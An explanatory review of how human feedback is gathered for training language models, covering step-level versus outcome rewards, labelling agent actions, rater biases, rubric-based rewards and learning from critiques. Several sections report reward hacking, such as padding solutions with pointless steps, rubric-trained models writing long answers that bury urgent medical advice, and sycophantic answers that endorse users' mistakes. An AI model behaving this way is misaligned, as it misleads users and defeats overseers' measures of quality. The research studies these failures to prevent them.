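These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller, controlled experiment. They used the large step-level model in place of raters to label the same solutions both step by step and as a whole. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data than whole-solution labels, whether those came from the large model or from checking the final answer. The large model's whole-solution labels were less likely than the answer check to reward a correct answer reached by wrong reasoning. This is good evidence that knowing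 where the error is helps, although the labels came from a model.

The amount of feedback explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Uesato and colleagues had only 9,856 step labels, about one for every 80 in PRM800K, so they initialized the step-level model with the outcome model's parameters. In a controlled experiment, Lightman and colleagues found that a small amount of step feedback worked about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback, which is consistent with the earlier result. The difficulty of the problems probably mattered too. If 95% of solutions to a hard problem are wrong, labelling another one "wrong" provides only 0.07 bits of information, but the location of the error is still informative.

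The studies also measured different things. Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy, so their result doesn't show how reliable step-level rewards remain when a model learns to exploit them.

### Step labels since 2025

Step labels from human raters have performed well compared with automatic substitutes. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models trained on labels from three sources, using ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. Human labels produced the best model with the least data. The second-best model, trained on an AI judge's labels for 860,000 solutions, passed 95–99% of correct solutions but located the error in only 22–44% of flawed ones, depending on the set of problems.

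The worst labels came from Monte Carlo estimation, which samples several ways of finishing a solution from a given step. In a common version, the step counts as correct if any of them reaches the right answer. A model continuing from step 6 of the school solution might calculate that 15% of 80 is 12 and arrive at $12, and the method would then wrongly label step 6 correct. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes this failure. A correct step can also be labelled wrong because the model finishing the solution is too weak. *SCAN* (2025) explains that the method estimates whether one particular model can succeed from a given point, not whether the step is right. Models that reflect on their work and correct themselves make the labels noisier, according to *Beyond the First Error* (2025). The method also takes a lot of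 computing. In that paper, labelling nearly a million steps took about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

A newer approach avoids step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model checks a solution by reasoning about it in writing, and is rewarded only for judging the outcome correctly. It also gets better at checking individual steps, much as the 2022 outcome model learned to recognise good steps. The approach requires tasks in which the validity of the steps determines the outcome. Where it works, raters' step labels may become more valuable for testing reward models than for training them.

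### Conversations and agents' actions

When a person rates a whole conversation, the model can change the person's preferences before they give the rating. This risk is mostly absent when they rate a single answer. Uesato and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an assistant trained to maximise a user's total satisfaction, which might steer the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user judges each reply separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't raise the reward for the reply that caused it. However, a user who judges replies one at a time may find a clarifying question unhelpful because they haven't yet seen the answer it leads to.

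An agent's actions are harder to judge than steps in mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from what eventually happens. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark from the Youtu-Agent Team for agents that operate a computer, uses the definition

an action is correct if P(success after the action) > P(success before it)

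Nobody can observe these probabilities, so raters have to estimate the direction of the change. A redundant click doesn't change the probability, and the team found such clicks mostly harmless and hard to identify reliably. Raters therefore labelled only 346 key actions, such as a useful move that wasn't obvious or a damaging one that looked reasonable. They also judged 272 whole runs, each under 25 steps long, on whether the computer ended in the requested state without harmful side effects. Some of the labelled actions were bad ones in successful runs or good ones in failed runs, and labelling them by the outcome of the whole run would have marked the bad ones as good and the good ones as bad.

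A run can fail for reasons outside the agent's control. *OSReward* (2026), which collected verdicts on whole runs, first filtered out those spoiled by network failures or anti-bot blocks, so that a "fail" would reflect the agent's own behaviour. Labelling and reviewing the remaining runs took about 800 hours of human work.

Raters can agree well about single actions when someone else has selected which actions they judge. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), an experienced annotator first removed uninformative steps such as waiting and clicking on empty space. Three people then labelled each of 2,264 actions as aligned with the task or as one of three kinds of misaligned action. Their agreement on Fleiss' kappa was 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

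Finding the action that caused a failure is much harder. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 22 graduate students in computer science label failed runs that averaged 156 steps. The students looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. In one run, the agent recorded a hotel's nightly price as the cost of two nights. Later checks fixed a separate budgeting mistake but not this one. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs differed by more than 20 steps. Experts settled the disagreements, and the final benchmark has 1,140 runs. The best AI method that Zhang and colleagues tested matched the final label in only 24.1% of runs.

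Labels like these need more than one rater if they are used for training. A negative reward placed 20 steps away from the action that caused the failure discourages actions that did no harm, and may be worse than a single judgement of the whole run.

### The four levels of Hattie and Timperley

Research on human learning uses "level" in another sense, for the aspect of the learner's work or character that feedback addresses. Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Let Me Teach You*, draw on this research to propose a scheme for feedback to language models. One of their sources is a 2007 model with four levels by the education researchers John Hattie and Helen Timperley. A teacher could comment on step 6 at any of these levels.

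| Level | What a teacher might say | Counterpart in training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Task: how well the learner did the work | "15% of 80 is 12, not 8" | Yes: labels and corrections of outputs |
| Process: the method behind the work | "Find 10% and 5%, then add them" | Partly: step labels, and critiques that suggest a method |
| Self-regulation: how learners monitor and direct themselves | "That discount looks small, so check it before going on" | Partly: rewards for checking and repairing steps |
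| Self: the learner as a person | "You're good at maths" | None |

The process level is broader than process feedback in the machine-learning sense. Marking a step as wrong corrects one calculation, and the model has to learn any general lesson from many such labels, whereas a reviewer can state the lesson directly in a written critique.

Borges and colleagues judged that the language models of the time did not seem capable of the more metacognitive levels, such as self-regulation, which involve thinking about one's own thinking. That judgement is now dated, because many reasoning models go back and repair their own steps. A rater could reward the school solution for catching the mistake at step 7. But the reward is for the written check, so a model could learn to write checks that look careful but catch no mistakes.

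Feedback at the self level, which evaluates the person rather than the work, usually gives even people little information about the task. It has no equivalent in model training, because a training update changes how likely particular outputs are. If a user types "good model" after an answer, training can use the comment only as a positive label on that answer or the surrounding conversation.

### What finer feedback costs

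Finer feedback usually takes more labour per output. Wu and colleagues report that marking faults and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question, but raters marked only one answer in that time and compared four, so marking took about four times as long per answer. Some of the difference may arise because raters also wrote a corrected version when marking. Raters can save time by stopping at the first error, and developers can save labour by choosing which outputs to label. In simulations by Lightman and colleagues, step labels were about 2.6 times as efficient when concentrated on convincing solutions, most of which had wrong answers.

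Raters also disagree more about where an error is than about whether there is one. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries. On a score where 1 would mean that all their marks matched, they reached only 0.28–0.34 when any overlap counted, and 0.11–0.20 when the type of error also had to match. Judging whole steps removes disagreement about where an error starts and ends, but raters can still disagree about what counts as a mistake. Raters for Uesato and colleagues agreed 92% of the time on the first wrong step in the training data, after the researchers had dropped the least consistent raters. For solutions with the right final answer, they agreed 87% of the time on whether all the reasoning was sound. This gives a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.34, because raters who approve almost everything would agree about 80% of the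 time by chance. Step labels are most needed for finding faulty reasoning behind right answers, which is also where raters find it hardest to agree.

Finally, rewarding steps can teach a model to produce steps that look right. Suppose each correct step earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The school solution then earns 8 points if steps 7 to 10 count as correct. Ten more lines of obvious but pointless arithmetic would raise it to 18, more than the 10 points for a flawless ten-step solution. Similarly, in the first phase of data collection for PRM800K, solutions grew one approved step at a time, and some got stuck in long sequences of reasonable statements that made little progress. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on step-level reward models can exploit flaws in those models without reasoning any better.

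Multiplying the step probabilities to score a solution prevents padding from raising the score, and a "positive" label that requires progress, as in PRM800K, discourages empty steps. Checking the final result as well guards against a series of plausible steps that leads to a wrong result.

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback where success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere. Process feedback also requires raters who understand the steps. Engineers can measure a chip's power consumption and area without knowing how to design its layout, but judging each design decision takes an expert. For most written work, a sensible default is to have raters mark spans and give a separate verdict on the whole answer, then to convert the marks to sentence or step labels for training. For long agent runs, it seems safer to start with a verdict on the run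 and questions about a few selected actions, and to search for the original cause of a failure only when several people can label the same run.

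## Telling raters what to judge

Whatever the form and level of the judgement, someone has to decide which qualities count. A team can ask raters which answer is better overall and leave that decision to them, ask for separate scores on named qualities, or have a rubric written for each prompt.

### One medical question judged in three ways

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) published a set of medical questions with rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications.

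Suppose a model writes two answers. Answer A lists the patient's blood values under headings, says his condition is severe and needs cautious treatment, works through the formula, and confidently recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B, in two sentences, recommends about 150 mEq and explains that the first dose should correct only part of the problem because correcting it too fast is risky.

If the team asks a rater without medical training which answer is better overall, the rater may well choose A, which is longer and sounds more expert. If the team instead asks for scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, safety, completeness and clarity, the rater has a reason to look up the dose. The rater might then give A scores of 2, 1, 4 and 5, and B scores of 5, 5, 2 and 4, so B wins by 16 points to 12. The two answers tie under the published rubric, as the marks below show.

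### What raters reward when the focus is open

An overall judgement lets raters consider qualities nobody thought to list, but it also lets them take shortcuts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected ratings of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers checked the texts for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

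A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but it was too rare in these texts for a fair test.

Their second experiment tested tone. Hidden instructions made the models write assertively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language, which produced another 1,500 texts. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of error. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer there. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. That may be because good answers sound more confident, but this wouldn't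 explain why raters missed more errors in assertive texts.

Raters also tend to favour answers that agree with the user. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this behaviour in five AI assistants and looked for its source in human feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or empathetic. A regression on these labels predicted the raters' choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

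No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features most predictive of a win. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

In a smaller test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had crowdworkers choose between an answer that corrected the user and a persuasive one that agreed. Five people without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. These raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the persuasive writing probably misled them more than any pleasure in being agreed with did. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, had a similar weakness, scoring the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an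 explanation, the model still scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

Later studies found similar behaviour in personal advice. *PARROT* (2025) reports that 11 models tested on the ELEPHANT benchmark affirmed users far more often than people do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. Sycophancy became a public issue in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o.

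The studies of 2023 could find preferences only for features that the researchers had listed in advance. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) discovered features automatically in seven datasets. For each dataset, a sparse autoencoder (a small network that describes each item by a few active features) learned 32 recurring differences between paired answers. A language model described each difference in words, and a regression estimated its effect on an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics.

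| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
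| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

Raters generally preferred structured formatting. They favored an informal tone in the Reddit and LMArena datasets but disliked it in PRISM, so a team that mixes such datasets may be training its model on contradictory preferences. Movva and colleagues held length constant because raters are already well known to prefer longer answers, at least when they read them. Without this control, features related to length appeared in the results.

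These effects are correlations, so they can mislead about why raters preferred an answer. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 percentage points. Raters probably didn't object to sustainability itself, since most described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest it was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise it where it is relevant.

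The penalty for refusals on LMArena is more worrying, because many of the refused requests were toxic and users voted for the answer that complied. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 such pairs, a reward model's accuracy on the safety part of a benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing would score 25%). Its accuracy on other qualities did not measurably change.

### Writing the guidelines

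Scoring named qualities makes raters consider accuracy even when an answer reads well, but a rater's overall impression can still affect every score. Hosking and colleagues tested this by including texts that the same model had written for a different request. These texts were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet raters reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, probably because a bad first impression influenced the other scores. Raters also agreed more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64), which take more effort to check.

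The definitions in that study are a good starting point for guidelines. Each is a yes-or-no question, and some clear up a likely confusion in advance. For example, raters had to judge factual errors "regardless of what the request said", and a separate question asked whether the text misrepresented the request. Guidelines that only tell raters to reward "helpful" answers are less clear, because raters interpret the word differently. Hosking and colleagues expect precise instructions, several examples and trained raters to reduce the problem but not remove it. Having different people score accuracy and style should also help, since someone who scores only accuracy has less reason to form an opinion of the prose.

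Guidelines should also say which quality takes priority when two conflict. The LMArena votes show what can happen when nobody tells raters how to treat a refusal of a harmful request. Raters also need the means to follow the guidelines, because telling them to prefer the truth does little good if they can't look anything up.

Instructions can't make up for answers that don't differ in the quality raters are asked to judge. Raters for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets got the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from many models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment used one model and prompted it for answers with diverse values, and these answers differed more in subject matter. Movva and colleagues suggest checking how the answers vary before paying for judgements.

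### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric for an individual prompt lists what a good answer to that prompt should contain, and often some faults it should avoid. Once an AI judge has marked each criterion, the most common way to turn the marks into a reward is a weighted sum, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) writes as

reward = [sum of wᵢ × sᵢ over all criteria] / [sum of the positive weights]

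Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and it is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The value sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion applies to the answer, and 0 if not. Results below 0 count as 0. Dividing by the positive weights makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

The bicarbonate question has six positive criteria, with weights that add up to 22, and one negative criterion.

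| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation of 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | No |
| Says that the condition is severe and needs caution | 2 | Yes | No |
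| Fails to mention the danger of correcting too fast | −1 | Yes | No |
| **Total** | | **9** | **9** |

Both answers score 9/22, or about 0.41, although A recommends five times the safe dose. A loses 1 point for ignoring the danger but gains 3 for quoting the patient's weight and blood values.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead give credit for each fault avoided and divide by the total of all weights, ignoring minus signs. Both answers then score 10/23, or about 0.43. An empty answer also scores 1/23, and would score much higher under a rubric with many heavily weighted faults.

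In training, Gunjal and colleagues compared each answer's reward with the average for 16 answers to the same prompt, so this rubric would favour neither A nor B over the other.

The best-known collection of expert rubrics is HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. Even with criteria this specific, physicians sometimes disagree on whether an answer meets them. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three leading AI models with human graders of medical and science answers. The models scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, which weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and is 100 for perfect agreement. The researchers say these scores are within the range of agreement between human graders on HealthBench and a similar benchmark. Replacing a physician with a strong model may therefore add little disagreement,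 but a single verdict on a criterion is uncertain whether a physician or a model gives it.

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics for training as well as testing. In one experiment, they trained small models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
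| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the three rubric conditions, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark, without a fixed formula for adding up the criteria. Elsewhere in the study, using the same general criteria, such as "response is concise", for every prompt did worse than using prompt-specific rubrics because the general criteria missed what each question required. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gains may reflect what that judge tends to accept.

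### Human-written and model-written rubrics

The difference between 34.8% and 35.9% is too small to show that models write better rubrics than clinicians. The larger gap between 32.0% and 35.9% suggests that a model writes a more useful rubric when it has a good reference answer to work from. In that case, some of the expertise in the rubric comes from whoever wrote that answer.

*RubricRAG* (2026) found that when models wrote rubrics for HealthBench questions on their own, they captured some of the general intent but not the detailed clinical criteria. Showing a model human rubrics for similar questions made its rubrics more like the human ones. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of agent safety, people revised the rubrics for 200 training examples. The revised rubrics were generally stricter than those from three AI models, which suggests that people mainly corrected criteria that were vague or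 too lenient.

A model may also write a sensible rubric for the wrong purpose. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), replacing human rubrics for students' short answers with model-written ones did not reliably preserve scoring accuracy. One human rubric was based on how many scientific questions a student had raised and whether they varied. The task did not specify what the teachers wanted to assess, and the model's version emphasised depth of understanding and specific biological concepts.

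Automatic methods for writing rubrics are improving. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that generates several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates good answers from bad, adds overlooked requirements and removes weak criteria. Its scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best competing automatic method's did. Training a model on its rubrics also gave a HealthBench result 4.5% better than the strongest competitor's. Both figures compare automatic methods with each other, so they don't show that a team can do without experts. Experts could reasonably write the reference answers and state the purpose of the task, have a model draft the criteria, and then tighten the draft.

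### Objections to rubrics

A rubric can reward only what its writers included, so one that mostly lists things to mention encourages a model to mention more things. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a strong judge and compared it with the original. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who saw no rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

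*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal in medicine and attributed it to the weighted sum. Training raised a small model's score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, which reflect a consensus among physicians and were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Cutting answers by 42% did not change the score, so length alone did not explain the fall. Under a weighted sum, a model that misses the crucial decision can make up the points with easy advice, as answer A does by quoting blood values.

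The proposed remedy is to group criteria so that a group earns points only if the answer meets all of them, and to give each group a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care. In the bicarbonate rubric, the criteria about the dose and its dangers could form one group worth 10 points, and the criteria about the calculation and the patient could form another worth 13. Answer B would earn 10/23, and Answer A would earn nothing because it fails at least one criterion in each group. In the experiment, this method raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. AI models did all the scoring, so clinicians might judge the damage differently. The damage also depends on the subject. In creative and other writing tasks, judges without a rubric overwhelmingly preferred the trained model.

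A model can also appear to meet a criterion without doing what the criterion was meant to reward. Answer A shows the calculation of 780 mEq but never notes the lower dose, so it meets only half of that criterion. A lenient judge might give it the 3 points anyway. A would then beat B by 0.55 to 0.41 under the weighted sum, and by 0.57 to 0.43 with the two groups. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 criteria that a judge had wrongly credited during training. The most common mistake, at 32.9%, was giving credit when one of several required elements was missing.

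A stronger judge helps a great deal. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Marking the two halves of a compound criterion separately would also be easier, but adding them in a weighted sum gives the model more easy points to collect. Giving credit only when both halves are met seems safer.

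Other recent methods change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to adapt to one fixed list.

Rubrics can also give a false impression of precision. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined a study in which three Korean language and literature students marked essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points. Essays by AI models scored 18.35 points higher on average than those by students. Two criteria, correct spelling and a suitable register, accounted for 44.7% of this apparently large difference in writing ability, and nearly every AI essay received full marks on each.

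The weights may deserve little trust. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional, the trained model scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% when the labels were kept. Letting the judge read the whole rubric and give one mark also worked better overall than a fixed sum in their experiments, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it recovered nearly 40% of the loss on the physicians' criteria. But a single mark doesn't show which criterion an answer failed. A team that trains on such marks can still have the judge record each criterion separately on a sample of answers, to see whether a rising score comes from, for example, safer doses or better spelling.

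## Writing critiques a model can learn from

When developers train a model on rubrics, the judge's assessment of each answer is reduced to one number. In a critique, the rater can explain where the answer went wrong, why it matters and what to do instead. But a critique that says only "not great" conveys less than a score on a five-point scale. A critique's value depends on what the rater writes and on whether the training method can use the text.

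### Verification and elaboration

Education researchers divide the content of feedback into verification, the judgement that an answer is right or wrong, and elaboration, which is everything else. Comparisons, ratings and outcome labels consist almost entirely of verification.

Borges and colleagues drew on research on teaching to make finer distinctions, and sorted the content of feedback into four areas. *Learner status* is what was right or wrong in the answer. *Goal* information shows the target, through the correct answer or an example solution. *Procedural* information gives instructions for the next attempt. *Peripheral* information is background, such as explaining a concept or clarifying the task. Of the 15 earlier projects they classified, 13 gave models information about learner status and eight gave instructions, but only three showed the target. Some projects treated very different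 kinds of content as equivalent.

These areas are part of a larger framework, FELT (feedback, errors, learner and task). All four parts affect which critique is useful. A task may have one correct answer or many acceptable ones. An error may be a wrong guess or a systematic mistake, and a systematic mistake needs an explanation more than a guess does. The learner is the model, with its prior knowledge and its training method. If that method accepts only scores, even the most careful critique must be reduced to a score before the model can learn from it.

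### Rewriting a weak critique

Answer A to the bicarbonate question applied the formula correctly but recommended giving the full 780 mEq in the first four hours, when a safe start is about 150 mEq. Suppose a clinician reviews it and writes "This answer is bad." A model revising the answer from that critique might change the headings instead of the dose. The table improves the critique one sentence at a time, using the dimensions along which Borges and colleagues say feedback can vary.

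| Sentence added | Dimension | What the learner can now do |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is unsafe." | Criteria: the qualities under judgement | Change the medical advice and leave the style alone |
| "It recommends 780 mEq in four hours, although the calculation is right." | Granularity and answer coverage: how detailed the feedback is, and how much of the answer it addresses | Change the recommendation and keep the calculation |
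| "780 mEq is the full correction, and giving it this fast can cause complications." | Information novelty: how much the learner didn't already know | Use a fact it may have lacked |
| "A safe first dose is about 150 mEq." | Target coverage: how much of the desired result the feedback shows | Check a new answer against the target |
| "Keep the calculation, recommend the smaller dose and explain why it is only a start." | Applicability of instructions: whether the learner can act on them | Revise the answer without guessing |

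The finished critique consists of the sentences in the table, the first of which replaces "This answer is bad". It has about 50 words, and each sentence rules out a revision that the original would have allowed.

The other four dimensions are purpose (to improve the answer or to clarify the task), style, valence (positive or negative) and mode (text alone or text with other media, such as images). They affect how the clinician delivers the critique more than what the model can do with it.

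A critique can also be too specific. The figure of 150 mEq corrects this answer but helps little with a patient of a different weight. A sentence such as "A formula for the total correction doesn't give the first dose" would apply to more cases. It seems sensible to include both in a critique used for training, since the specific figure makes a correct revision likely and the general sentence may help with other prompts.

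Borges and colleagues expected all ten dimensions of their framework to affect how a model responds, but acknowledged that they had not tested this on models. No later study appears to have varied the dimensions one by one. Several training experiments compare critiques with a bare verdict or no feedback, which tests the most basic claim, that elaboration adds something.

### Evidence from human learners

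The effect of feedback on people varies widely. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measured effects from 23,663 observations and found that feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average but lowered it in more than a third of cases (Borges and colleagues cite 38%). Kluger and DeNisi later wrote that they had found no evidence that feedback about success and feedback about failure differ in their average effects. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 studies of students and found an average gain of 0.48 standard deviations, again with wide variation. The effect depended substantially on how much information the feedback contained, and it was larger for cognitive and motor skills than for motivation or behaviour.

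These findings are about students and may not hold for models. A student may reject a critique or lose motivation, and neither reaction has an obvious counterpart in a training update. A critique's effect on a model depends on what the training algorithm does with the text, and some algorithms would discard the details that help a student. It is still plausible that informative feedback works better for models too, because a vague critique doesn't show either kind of learner what to change.

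### Refining an answer and imitating the result

Ordinary RLHF has no place for a paragraph of advice, since the Bradley-Terry formula needs a winner and a loser. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, solved this by turning each critique into a better answer and training on that. They worked with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and with summaries of Reddit posts:

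1. A model writes a summary of a post.
2. A person writes a critique of the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. The model sees the post, the summary and the critique, and writes five revised summaries.
4. The model is also the judge: it answers yes-or-no questions about whether each revision takes up the critique, and the revision with the highest average probability of "yes" wins.
5. Fine-tuning makes the winning revision more likely as a response to the post alone.

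The quantity that step 5 maximises is

average of log π(x₁ | c)

where c is the post, x₁ is the winning revision and π(x₁ | c) is the probability that the model writes it. The critique doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only because it helped to produce x₁, and the trained model has to write good summaries without anyone's advice.

Scheurer and colleagues derive the simple formula above from a more general aim, a model that writes each summary with a probability proportional to exp(β × R), where R is the summary's quality. This resembles the exp(r/τ) relation in RLHF, with β in place of 1/τ. As β becomes extremely large, only the best revision remains, which gives the simple formula.

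Paid annotators wrote 5,000 critiques. For each post, they also wrote their own summary and compared two others. The data and the human evaluations cost $40,000. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 wrote the first summaries, but the three trained models in the table started from the original GPT-3. Evaluators compared summaries from all four models with the human-written ones.

| Training | Preferred to human summaries |
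|---|---|
| None: the instruction-tuned model that wrote the first summaries | 22.5% |
| Imitating that model's first summaries | 27.3% |
| Imitating human summaries | 28.9% |
| Imitating revised summaries | 31.3% |

Each trained model's figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the advantage over imitating human summaries could easily be due to chance. Even a tie would be notable, because critiquing one shortcoming is usually less work than writing a new summary. A reward model trained on the comparisons did better than any of these methods when it picked the best of 64 summaries. When it picked from summaries by the model trained on revisions, evaluators preferred the result to human summaries 50.8% of the time. The critiques and the comparisons therefore seem to have contributed different information.

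Simply asking the model for another attempt produced about half of the total gain from revision. Evaluators preferred the revision to the original summary 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a critique, 63.9% when it had one, and 69.1% when the judge also picked the best of five. The critique had a clearer effect on the fault it described. Revisions fixed that fault 30.8% of the time without the critique, 49.6% with it, and 57.4% after selection, so even the selected revisions often left the fault in place.

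The content of the critiques probably mattered too. The same group's earlier paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), reported roughly human-level summaries with only 100 critiques. In the 2023 study, a model trained using 100 critiques wrote worse summaries than the model that had written the originals. The researchers wrote the 2022 critiques themselves and often described what the revised summary should include, which is goal information. Annotators wrote the 2023 critiques, which were more varied. The studies also differed in other ways, including how revisions were chosen, so the comparison only suggests that describing the target helps.

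Models no longer need to be as large as early results suggested to learn from critiques. On an early test in which models had to remove particular words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right result 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.2%. By 2026, models with 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of the size of the largest GPT-3, could learn from critiques of their mathematics.

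### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

A model trained to imitate only good revisions learns nothing from failed ones. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines critiques with rewards so that the model can also learn from failures. The model answers a prompt, receives a critique and tries again, and each attempt receives a reward. Critiques are available only during training, and the aim is to improve the model's first answer.

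On most of the tasks, putting the critique into the conversation and rewarding both attempts produced a model whose first answers were only about as good as those of a model trained without critiques. The model had learned to use advice that it would not have in practice. Song and colleagues therefore tried two ways of making the critique improve the first answer.

*Self-distillation* treats the second answer as a lesson for the first. Write x for the prompt, y₁ for the answer written after the critique, R(y₁) for its reward, and b for the average reward of the first attempts at that prompt. The update is

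average of (R(y₁) − b) × ∇ log π(y₁ | x)

The last part, ∇ log π(y₁ | x), is the change to the model that would make y₁ more likely given the prompt without the critique. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, so b is 0.25. A correct second answer then has a weight of 0.75 and becomes more likely as a first answer, while a wrong one has a weight of −0.25 and becomes less likely.

Reinforcement learning often sets b to the average reward of answers from the same round, which here would mean the average over the second answers. But if the critiques are so good that 95% of second answers are right, all eight will be right about two thirds of the time. In those cases, every reward would equal the average, so every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing, even if most of its first answers were still wrong.

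The update also omits a correction that theory requires. The model writes its second answers after seeing the critique, so an exact calculation would multiply each update by the answer's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. That ratio is a product over every token. For a 200-token answer, it is about 0.02 if each token is 2% less likely without the critique, and about 52 if each is 2% more likely. With such extreme weights, a few answers dominate training. Omitting the correction introduces some bias, but it made training more stable and gave better results.

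*Feedback prediction*, which the researchers call feedback modelling, trains the model to write the critique itself. The model maximises

average total reward − λ × average of [−log π(critique | prompt, answer)]

The bracket is large when the model assigns low probability to the critic's words, and λ sets how much this counts against the reward. The method's advantage is greatest when the model almost always fails. On one puzzle the untrained model was right 0.1% of the time, so a right-or-wrong reward would distinguish only about one attempt in a thousand from the rest, whereas critiques give the model something to learn from in each failed attempt.

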